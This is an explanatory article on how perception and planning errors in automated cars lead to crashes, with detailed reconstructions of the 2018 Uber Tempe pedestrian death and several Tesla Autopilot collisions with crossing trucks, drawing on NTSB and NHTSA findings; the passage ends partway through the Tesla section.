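# Edge-case perception failures in automated driving crashes

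## What happens in an automated car between sensing an object and braking for it?

An automated car measures its surroundings many times a second. Its perception stack, made up of sensors and software, detects objects, classifies them, tracks them and predicts where they will go. A planning program then picks the car's path and speed, and a control program turns these into steering, throttle and braking. Each step relies on the output of the one before, so a car can sense an object early and still hit it, even if no part is broken.

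Investigators have documented several crashes of this kind. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected 5.6 seconds earlier. Cars running Tesla's Autopilot drove into trucks crossing the road ahead and into parked emergency vehicles. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the street. Robotaxi recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026 have involved the same problem.

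### Sensing

Suppose a person steps off a kerb at night, 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph. The car covers about 20 metres a second, so it will reach her in four seconds. Three kinds of sensor can detect her.

A camera records fine detail and colour, which makes it the best of the three for telling a person from a post. But it depends on the available light. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists glare, a low sun, raindrops on the lens and the loss of contrast in fog among the things that degrade its image. A camera also doesn't measure distance directly, so software must estimate it from the geometry of the image.

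Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points, each with a position in three dimensions. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. But fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, and some surfaces absorb most of their light.

Radar does the same with radio waves, and it works well in darkness and bad weather. It also measures speed directly, as *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) notes, but its returns are too sparse to show an object's outline. It measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, which is almost zero for a person walking straight across the road. The waves also bounce off walls and other reflective surroundings, producing "ghost" targets where there is no object.

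Designers combine sensors so that one can compensate when another performs poorly, but some conditions impair more than one. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates both cameras and lidar as poor in heavy rain, fog or snow, and only radar as very good. In a downpour, the car therefore relies most on radar, which is the least able of the three to identify what it detects.

On a clear night, a person at the kerb should be within range of an automated car's sensors. The Uber car in the Tempe crash had one roof lidar with a range of over 100 metres in every direction, eleven cameras, and eight radars that reached 180 metres in a narrow beam or 65 metres in a wide one. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, describes this equipment in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

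### From detection to braking

Detection means finding a group of these returns that belongs to one object. In lidar data, the software fits a three-dimensional box around the points. If it fits no box around the person, the later steps have no object to process. Slow detection can do similar damage. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025), a study of two industry-grade driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, explains that a system working at ten frames a second drops any frame that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to process. The researchers altered recorded lidar data so that the detectors found more objects. Average processing time rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds, the share of dropped frames rose by 9 percent, and the predicted paths of surrounding objects shifted significantly.

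The software then classifies the object by giving it a label. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for anything unknown. A wrong label matters, even though the car should avoid hitting any of these things, because later steps use the label to predict how the object will move.

Tracking links the detections of one object from frame to frame. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 centimetres between two scans taken a tenth of a second apart. The software works out her speed and direction from a series of such positions, called the tracking history, because a single position gives neither. Trackers sometimes lose an object or swap the identities of two objects that pass close together. When the Uber software reclassified an object, NTSB found, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. An error in classification therefore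 caused an error in tracking, even if every measured position was right.

Path prediction estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. Uber's software combined the object's tracking history with a typical goal for its class. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to follow the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their observed speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

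If the system labels the person from the kerb as a bicycle and has no tracking history for her, it predicts that she will travel along the road in her current lane. If it labels her "other", it predicts that she will stay where she is. Both predictions are wrong, because she is walking towards the car's lane. The planning program compares her predicted path with the car's, finds that they don't cross, and leaves the speed unchanged. The planner has worked correctly on a wrong input, so the car does not brake for her even though it has detected her.

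Some newer designs are meant to stop errors from passing down the chain like this. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes systems that drop the separate tracking step and others that give the predictor probabilities instead of a single label, so that an object can be treated as possibly a bicycle and possibly a pedestrian. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two designs on nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software. The design that carried the uncertainty forward performed better in complex scenarios, but the test doesn't show how much the method would help on a road.

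A correct prediction must also come early enough for the car to brake. The Uber software limited its own braking to 7 metres per second squared and increased it gradually, by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At 45 mph, a car braking within those limits needs roughly 42 metres to stop (about 29 if full braking began immediately). If the person is 80 metres away, that leaves 38 metres, or a little under two seconds, between the first sensor return and the decision to brake. If the software does not predict that she will be in the car's path until she is 40 metres away, the car can no longer stop before reaching her. Braking hard could still reduce the impact speed, but when the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, Uber's software instead sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

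Many ordinary cars have a separate safeguard, automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision. AEB also depends on sensors and on software that interprets their data.

### Who catches the error

What happens after a perception error depends on who is supervising the car, which varies with the kind of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

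Level 2 driver assistance, such as Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road throughout. According to the plain-language chart in SAE Update (2022), "You must constantly supervise these support features", and the driver must steer or brake whenever safety requires it. If the car fails to brake for the person at the kerb, catching the error is the driver's job, even if the driver has looked away.

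An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within set limits. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5 and includes avoiding crashes in the system's task. A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over, but a Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, has to deal with its own failures. When it cannot complete a trip, it tries to reach a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that, despite the name, such a stop is not necessarily the least risky option.

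Companies developing an ADS often put a test operator behind the wheel. Uber's operators had to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. In practice, this is the job of a Level 2 driver, even though the developers intend the car to drive itself.

A car with no operator on board may still have a remote assistant. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a remote assistant can tell a stuck vehicle where to go but, unlike a remote driver, does not take over the driving. According to Koopman, the Cruise car had no continuous remote supervisor, and remote staff connected to it only after the impact. Nobody was therefore in a position to catch an error in such a car in the seconds before a collision.

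### Conditions the design covers, and conditions it does not

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which the international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". Uber's cars in Tempe were designed to drive on mapped routes on urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph, in daylight or darkness, and in any weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would not engage off the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

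A system can stay inside its ODD and still meet conditions that were rare in its tests. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the mix of conditions in training or testing and the mix in use. Pham and colleagues ran Apollo on nuScenes, a public collection of a thousand 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3 percent of nearly 300,000 lidar frames. A car working outside a stadium as the crowd leaves could meet frames like that for half an hour. Because detection slows as the number of objects grows, a good average on the recordings would be a poor guide to the car's performance during that half hour.

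ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. The specification may be incomplete, so that the system cannot process an uncommon road sign its designers never provided for, or the technology may fall short, for instance because a sensor's range is too limited. Either weakness can have no effect until some condition on the road triggers it. In one of the standard's examples, an AEB system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

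Broken parts fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. Possenti and colleagues use this division to sort sensor problems: a camera with dead pixels has a fault, whereas a camera dazzled by a low sun is working, but in conditions that expose its limits. Inspectors can find a fault by comparing a part with its specification, but that comparison won't reveal a gap in the specification itself. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency may be unknown at any given point in a system's life.

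### Why not brake for everything?

If an automated car braked whenever any sensor reported something ahead, even a very low rate of false alarms would cause needless braking. A car that checks the road ten times a second for eight hours makes 288,000 checks. If one check in 100,000 produced a false alarm, the car would brake for nothing about three times a day, perhaps with another vehicle close behind.

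Detectors give each possible object a score, and the software ignores any object that scores below a threshold set by the designers. Raising the threshold removes more phantoms, which are detections where no real object exists, but it also causes the software to ignore more real objects.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) counted phantom detections and missed objects for research detectors running on recorded drives. On the nuScenes recordings, CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone, detected 40,172 phantom cars and missed 3,554 real ones. BEVFusion, which adds cameras, detected over 90% fewer phantom cars (3,440) but missed slightly more real ones (3,865).

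Individual errors could last many seconds. One phantom object stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, and by the researchers' measure, responding to it would have reduced the car's speed by a total of about 26 km/h. On another set of recordings, BEVFusion produced no detection matching a real car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds.

These figures overstate the errors a car on sale would make. The researchers kept every detection that scored at least 0.1, a low threshold, and counted a car as missed if the software placed it more than two metres from its true position. Most of the errors would have called for little or no braking. No vehicle acted on any of them, so the counts illustrate the trade-off but do not measure crash risk.

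Designers can also make the software wait before braking, because a false detection, unlike a real object, will often disappear. The NTSB reports that Uber, worried about false alarms, had its software hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. At 45 mph, the car travels 20 metres in that second. Uber relied on the test operator to step in, but the software didn't alert her when the second began.

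## Why did Uber's test car not brake for a woman it had detected 5.6 seconds earlier?

Shortly before 10 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was heading north on Mill Avenue in Tempe, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. It was in the right-hand lane, travelling at just under the 45 mph limit. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the nearest crosswalk was 116 metres further on. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

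The driving system logged no sensor or system failure on that trip, so the failure was a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction. NTSB investigators used the car's data, which Uber provided, to reconstruct how the software had labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
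|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
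| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car lost a little speed before the final second because the software had planned to slow gently for a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg.

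Her position on the road explains most of the software's predictions. When radar first detected her, she was about 107 metres from the car and three metres out from the central median, where two left-turn lanes begin to form. Two lanes for through traffic lay ahead of her, and the car was in the further one. She stepped into the nearer, left-hand lane about 3.9 seconds before the impact and had partly entered the car's lane by 1.5 seconds before it. Between those times, the software alternated between predicting that she was standing still in the left-hand lane and that she was moving along it with the traffic, neither of which would have brought her into the car's path.

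### A new object at every change of label

Lidar detected Herzberg 0.4 seconds after radar did. Radar had already estimated her speed, but the software treated the lidar detection as a new object, so it had no past positions to calculate her movement from. It labelled her "other" and predicted that she would stay still.

A second later the label changed to "vehicle". The change erased her tracking history, so the software again had only one usable position and predicted that she would stay put. The new label lasted 0.3 seconds, long enough for the software to build a short history, combine it with a vehicle's usual goal and predict that she would follow the lane. Within a tenth of a second the label began to switch between "vehicle" and "other", and each switch erased the history again. At 2.6 seconds before impact the label changed to "bicycle", which also erased the history. The software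 again predicted that she would stay put, then a tenth of a second later predicted that she would ride along the left-hand lane.

The software changed its label for her at least seven times in 4.4 seconds. If it had kept her positions throughout, they would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Based on the NTSB's lane widths, she walked roughly three metres towards the car's lane in the 1.7 seconds between the first detection and her entry into the left-hand lane. A projection at the same speed would have put her in the car's lane a little over two seconds later. When she entered the left-hand lane, the car was still about 74 metres from the point of impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits.

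The lost history only partly explains the failure. Whenever a label lasted long enough to give the software some history, it still predicted travel along the lane, not across it. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed an object's past movement against the goal assigned to its class. A person on foot moves only about half a metre in 0.3 seconds, so the goal probably outweighed such a short record. A longer history might have corrected the prediction, but a wrong label would still have biased it towards the wrong path.

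Even the prediction that finally triggered the emergency was wrong. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software again labelled her a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the car's lane, when she was walking across it. The car recognised the danger only because she was already in front of it.

### What the software could do about people crossing away from a crosswalk

People often summarize the crash by saying that Uber had not programmed its car for jaywalkers. That summary has some basis. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the crash investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and the final report uses nearly the same words.

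But both documents also explain that the software could predict such a crossing for someone it continuously labelled a pedestrian. It assigned no goal to people away from a crosswalk, so its prediction depended on that label staying the same. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian during those 5.6 seconds.

It is less clear why the software never labeled her a pedestrian. In one sentence of its report, the NTSB attributes this, too, to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. But the rules the investigators describe connect crosswalks with an object's goal, and none of them makes the label depend on location. Elsewhere the NTSB treats the wrong labels as an ordinary limitation of a system under development, since identifying objects is hard for any automated car. Her bicycle may have contributed, because the software had separate labels for pedestrians and cyclists, and a person pushing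 a bicycle looks partly like each. The investigators did not test that explanation.

The crossing was an edge case for the software, which was not properly designed to handle it, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing this way. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk and had not managed it adequately.

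### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had Herzberg classified as an "other" object partly in the car's lane, and it planned to steer right around her. This plan would have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg kept walking in the direction the car planned to steer. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that it could no longer steer around her.

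The software then recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would require exceeding the software's own limits on deceleration (7 m/s²) or on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes (5 m/s³). It began action suppression, its one-second hold on braking. After that second, it was programmed to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits, not if it could only soften the impact.

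These rules made hard braking unlikely in any real emergency. An emergency was by definition a situation that needed more braking than the software was permitted to apply. After another second at 43 mph, the car would be about 19 metres closer and would need to brake even harder. The software could brake only if the situation had eased by then, for instance because the object had moved away or the first estimate was too pessimistic. If someone stayed in front of the car, the design left the response to the operator.

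The NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking may be technically reasonable, because a system under development will sometimes detect hazards that do not exist. It objected to Uber's combination of a one-second delay and a ban on using the brakes to reduce the force of a collision. Each choice removed some protection, and nothing else in the car made up for the loss.

### What braking could have achieved

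The recorded speeds allow an estimate of what would have happened if the car had begun to brake when it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. It was then travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). Calculated from these speeds, the car covered about 22.3 metres before hitting the woman.

A car that starts at speed *u* and brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* ends at speed *v*, where *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, *v*² is 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3, or about 60, so the car would have reached her at 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

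But Uber's software could not brake at 7 m/s² immediately. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. During the build-up, the car would have lost ½ × 5 × *t*² metres per second after *t* seconds. It would have covered the 22.3 metres in about 1.24 seconds, losing only 3.8 metres per second.

Police tested the car's braking on that stretch of road and found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. If it had braked at that rate from the start, it would have stopped in 20.6 metres.

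| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Result |
|---|---|
| As it happened | Impact at 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits | Impact at about 35 mph |
| Constant 7 m/s² from the first instant | Impact at about 17 mph |
| Constant 0.92 g from the first instant | Stop less than two metres short of her |

This idealised calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly. At this speed, a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the whole margin in the last row, and with a delay of a fifth of a second the car would have hit her at about 14 mph. The calculation also leaves out her own movement, which would have made a collision less likely. At a constant 7 metres per second squared, the car would have arrived almost half a second later than it did, and she would have been further across the lane.

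The jerk limit made the largest difference. Removing action suppression alone would have brought the alert and the gradual slowdown forward by a second, to about 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car still would not have braked hard, because the software would have classified the collision as unavoidable within its limits. Allowing the car to brake to soften the impact, with no other change, would have taken effect only 0.2 seconds before the collision, when the jerk limit would have let the car lose only a small fraction of 1 mph. Even with both changes, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, so Uber also had to relax the jerk limit before late recognition could lead to useful braking.

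None of these emergency rules would have mattered if the software had correctly predicted the woman's path earlier. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle in the next lane, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped without exceeding either limit.

### The Volvo's own emergency brakes

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both systems worked when a person was driving the car but turned off when the operator activated Uber's system.

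Uber and Volvo gave NTSB investigators two reasons for this. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent it a braking command.

Volvo later simulated how its own equipment would have responded in Tempe. Its engineers made 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. In the simulation, the sensors identified her as on a collision course from 50 metres away. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and automatic emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because the braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

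Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) began to act only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the difference between the two systems arose because Volvo's then braked hard while Uber's waited.

The simulation came from the manufacturer, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. Physical tests partly support the result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme had tested another Volvo with the same generation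 of equipment, and that car avoided an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. These tests make it likely that an ordinary XC90 would have hit Herzberg far more slowly, if at all, but they do not prove that she would have lived.

Uber's system could drive the whole route, so it was more capable in most respects than the Volvo equipment it had replaced. But the NTSB judged it inferior in some aspects of avoiding a collision.

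### The operator

An inward-facing camera recorded where Vasquez was looking. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the nearly three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

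The operator and the investigators disagree about what she was looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been paying attention to the tablet used to record unusual events. The tablet's data show that she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes before the crash and that it displayed nothing requiring her input. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to Fox News, her lawyers later argued that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show, "The Voice", was playing. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested that claim.

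A driver who was watching the road may have had more time to stop than the car's forward video suggests. In the video, Herzberg emerges from darkness only in the last two seconds, starting with her white shoes, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the road considerably brighter to the eye than on the recording. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer in similar dark clothing, holding a bicycle, at the edge of the left-turn lane. A colleague driving the crashed car could see her from 194 metres away. The colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows how far away a pedestrian was visible, not when an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

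When radar detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a bend, where drivers do not usually look outside their lane. The NTSB therefore also counted the operator's time to respond from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and Herzberg was stepping into the next lane. It calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time, and put the total time available to notice her and react at 2 to 4 seconds.

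That estimate seems cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time remaining before the impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, and this one would have needed only about 21 metres to stop. By the idealised calculation above, the car could have begun full braking as late as 1.2 seconds before the original impact. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

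### Automation complacency

The operator's inattention was a foreseeable result of the way Uber ran its tests. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely because it usually works. The research it cites, from air traffic control, aviation, industrial monitoring and other settings, shows that people detect failures less well when those failures are rare, so supervision can get worse as a system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

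The investigators also described her behaviour as deliberate, and the evidence supports both descriptions. She was already streaming the show before the car reached a public road, so her inattention on this trip did not develop gradually from a long period of monitoring the road. Yet a person is more likely to start a television show at the wheel after dozens of uneventful trips. Uber already had a ban on phones, which addresses the deliberate act but does much less about the conditions that make it tempting.

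Uber had made those conditions worse about five months before the crash. Until then, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and another in the passenger seat to record events on a laptop. The company replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to make notes, and had nobody beside her who might notice a hazard or object to her using a phone.

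Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so Uber could have checked on its operators. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

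Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement attached to the board's report that Uber's managers had also been complacent. He said the company had removed the second person because the testing seemed to be going so well, and he called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

### How the NTSB assigned the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by failing to adequately assess safety risks, effectively oversee operators, and adequately address automation complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. At the time, Uber's division for automated cars had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

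The investigators also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, which tests found in her blood. They listed the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as another factor. The state did not require Uber to submit an application or safety plan for tests with an operator on board.

That statement of cause includes no software error, despite the many wrong labels in the timeline, because the NTSB regarded errors as inevitable in a system under development and asked what protection remained when one occurred. An attentive operator, a second person in the car or the Volvo's AEB might each have prevented the death without any improvement in Uber's perception stack. This reasoning suits a test car with someone at the wheel, but it is less useful for a car with no operator, where the software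 has to detect its own errors or operate safely despite them.

The NTSB's finding is also not a judgment of blame. The agency investigates to prevent further accidents, and federal rules exclude fault and legal liability from its work.

### Uber's changes and the criminal case

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. On 20 December it began testing again on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. If the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and reported it to a supervisor.

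By then Uber had changed most of the rules that governed the car's behaviour in the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assume that a pedestrian meant to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression in stages and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe as well as to prevent one. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. In the idealised calculation above, with deceleration still capped at 7 m/s², this change would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

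The Volvo's warning and AEB now stayed on while Uber's system was driving. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed which system should have priority when both tried to brake. It had taken about nine months to overcome the obstacles that had led them to switch off AEB.

Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. This result is weaker than it may appear because Uber made the changes with this crash in mind and then tested them on the same crash. The software also contained other changes, as NTSB notes, so the result cannot show which change made the difference.

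The company also said that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. Its evidence came from driving at up to 25 mph, where a car needs far less distance to stop than at 45 mph and has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake. Uber was still testing only on the Pittsburgh loop when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019.

The criminal case concerned only the operator, Vasquez, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber had already settled quickly with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was convicted of an undesignated felony,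 which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour after she completed probation.

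## Why did Autopilot drive into trucks crossing its path?

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for slower vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is responsible for watching the road, a job Uber paid someone to do in its test car.

In three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was crossing the road ahead. The NTSB published full reports on two of them: *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), on a crash near Williston, Florida, and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, on one in Delray Beach, Florida. The third crash happened in Warrenton, Virginia. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S.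 vehicle safety regulator, describes it in one paragraph of *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| | Williston, May 2016 | Delray Beach, March 2019 | Warrenton, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 | 2023 Model Y |
| Speed | 74 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) | "Highway speed" |
| Autosteer on before impact | About 6.2 minutes | 9.9 seconds | Not given |
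| Driver's last input | Raised the cruise speed 1 min 51 s before impact | No force on the wheel in the last 7.7 seconds | Not given |
| Collision warning | None | None | Not given |
| Automatic braking | None | None | Not given |

### Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, 40, was heading east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a median. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. His car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed him. Police cited the truck driver for failing to yield.

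Both drivers had time to react. The car came over a crest 1,132 feet (345 metres) from the point of impact, and from then on each driver could have seen the other for up to 10.4 seconds. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of a defect investigation that the crash prompted, calculates that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, but he neither braked nor steered.

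The car may also have had room to stop. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control could brake at up to half the acceleration of gravity (0.5 g), which stops a car from 74 mph in about 112 metres. Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), a summary of the NTSB's technical file, gives the radar's range as 525 feet (160 metres) in ideal conditions. If the software had identified the truck as a hazard at that distance, cruise-control braking would have been enough to stop the car in time. It is uncertain whether the trailer was already blocking the lane by then, because the truck's recorder lost some data when someone moved the truck the next day.

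Brown had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car checked his engagement by measuring the force he applied to the steering wheel, and it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. Above 45 mph, the software waited one to five minutes before first showing a message to hold the wheel. It showed that message seven times and followed it with a chime six times. After each chime he touched the wheel for one to three seconds, and the warnings stopped. The NTSB concluded that he was not paying attention to the road but could not determine why.

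### Delray Beach and Warrenton

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a truck left a farm driveway beside US Highway 441, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and began to cross the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. A Model 3 was approaching in the right-hand lane. Its 50-year-old driver had switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before impact. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint and passed underneath, killing the driver. It then coasted another 1,680 feet.

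He had less time than Brown. The truck pulled out only after another car had passed in front of it, about four seconds before the crash. At 69 mph, a car travels about 123 metres in four seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the police did in their Tempe test would have needed about 99 metres to stop. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

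The car crashed before Autopilot was due to warn the driver. At 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds without force on the wheel, but the car hit the trailer after 7.7 seconds. The NTSB took the lack of force as a sign that the driver had disengaged from driving, probably because he relied too much on Autopilot. That evidence is weak by itself, since the agency had argued after the Williston crash that touching the wheel is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking. His failure to brake for a truck in plain view is better evidence that he had disengaged.

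At Warrenton, the Model Y struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway with cross traffic. After inspecting the car and the site, NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

### What the sensors could recognise

The NTSB found that Tesla's system at Williston was "not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". According to NHTSA, the car's camera fed a chip called the EyeQ3, made by the supplier Mobileye, which classified objects using a large collection of images of vehicles from behind. Those images suited a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions, but the side of a trailer was not what NHTSA calls a "true" target in that collection, so the software had no learned class to match it to.

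The radar had a similar limit. According to NHTSA, it was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed of its own towards or away from the sensor, so its echo resembles that of a fixed object, which driver assistance systems often ignore to avoid false alarms. This explanation is inferred from how radar works, because neither agency published what the radar recorded as the trucks crossed.

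A more specific explanation is that the radar misclassified the trailer as an overhead sign or a bridge. This is plausible because the lower edge of the Delray Beach trailer was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road, with open space beneath. But the explanation remains unconfirmed, and neither agency reached that conclusion in its reports on these crashes.

Tesla's automatic emergency braking activated only when the camera and radar both detected an obstacle. This prevented many false alarms, because the two sensors seldom falsely detected the same object. But it also meant that the system would not brake if either sensor missed a real obstacle.

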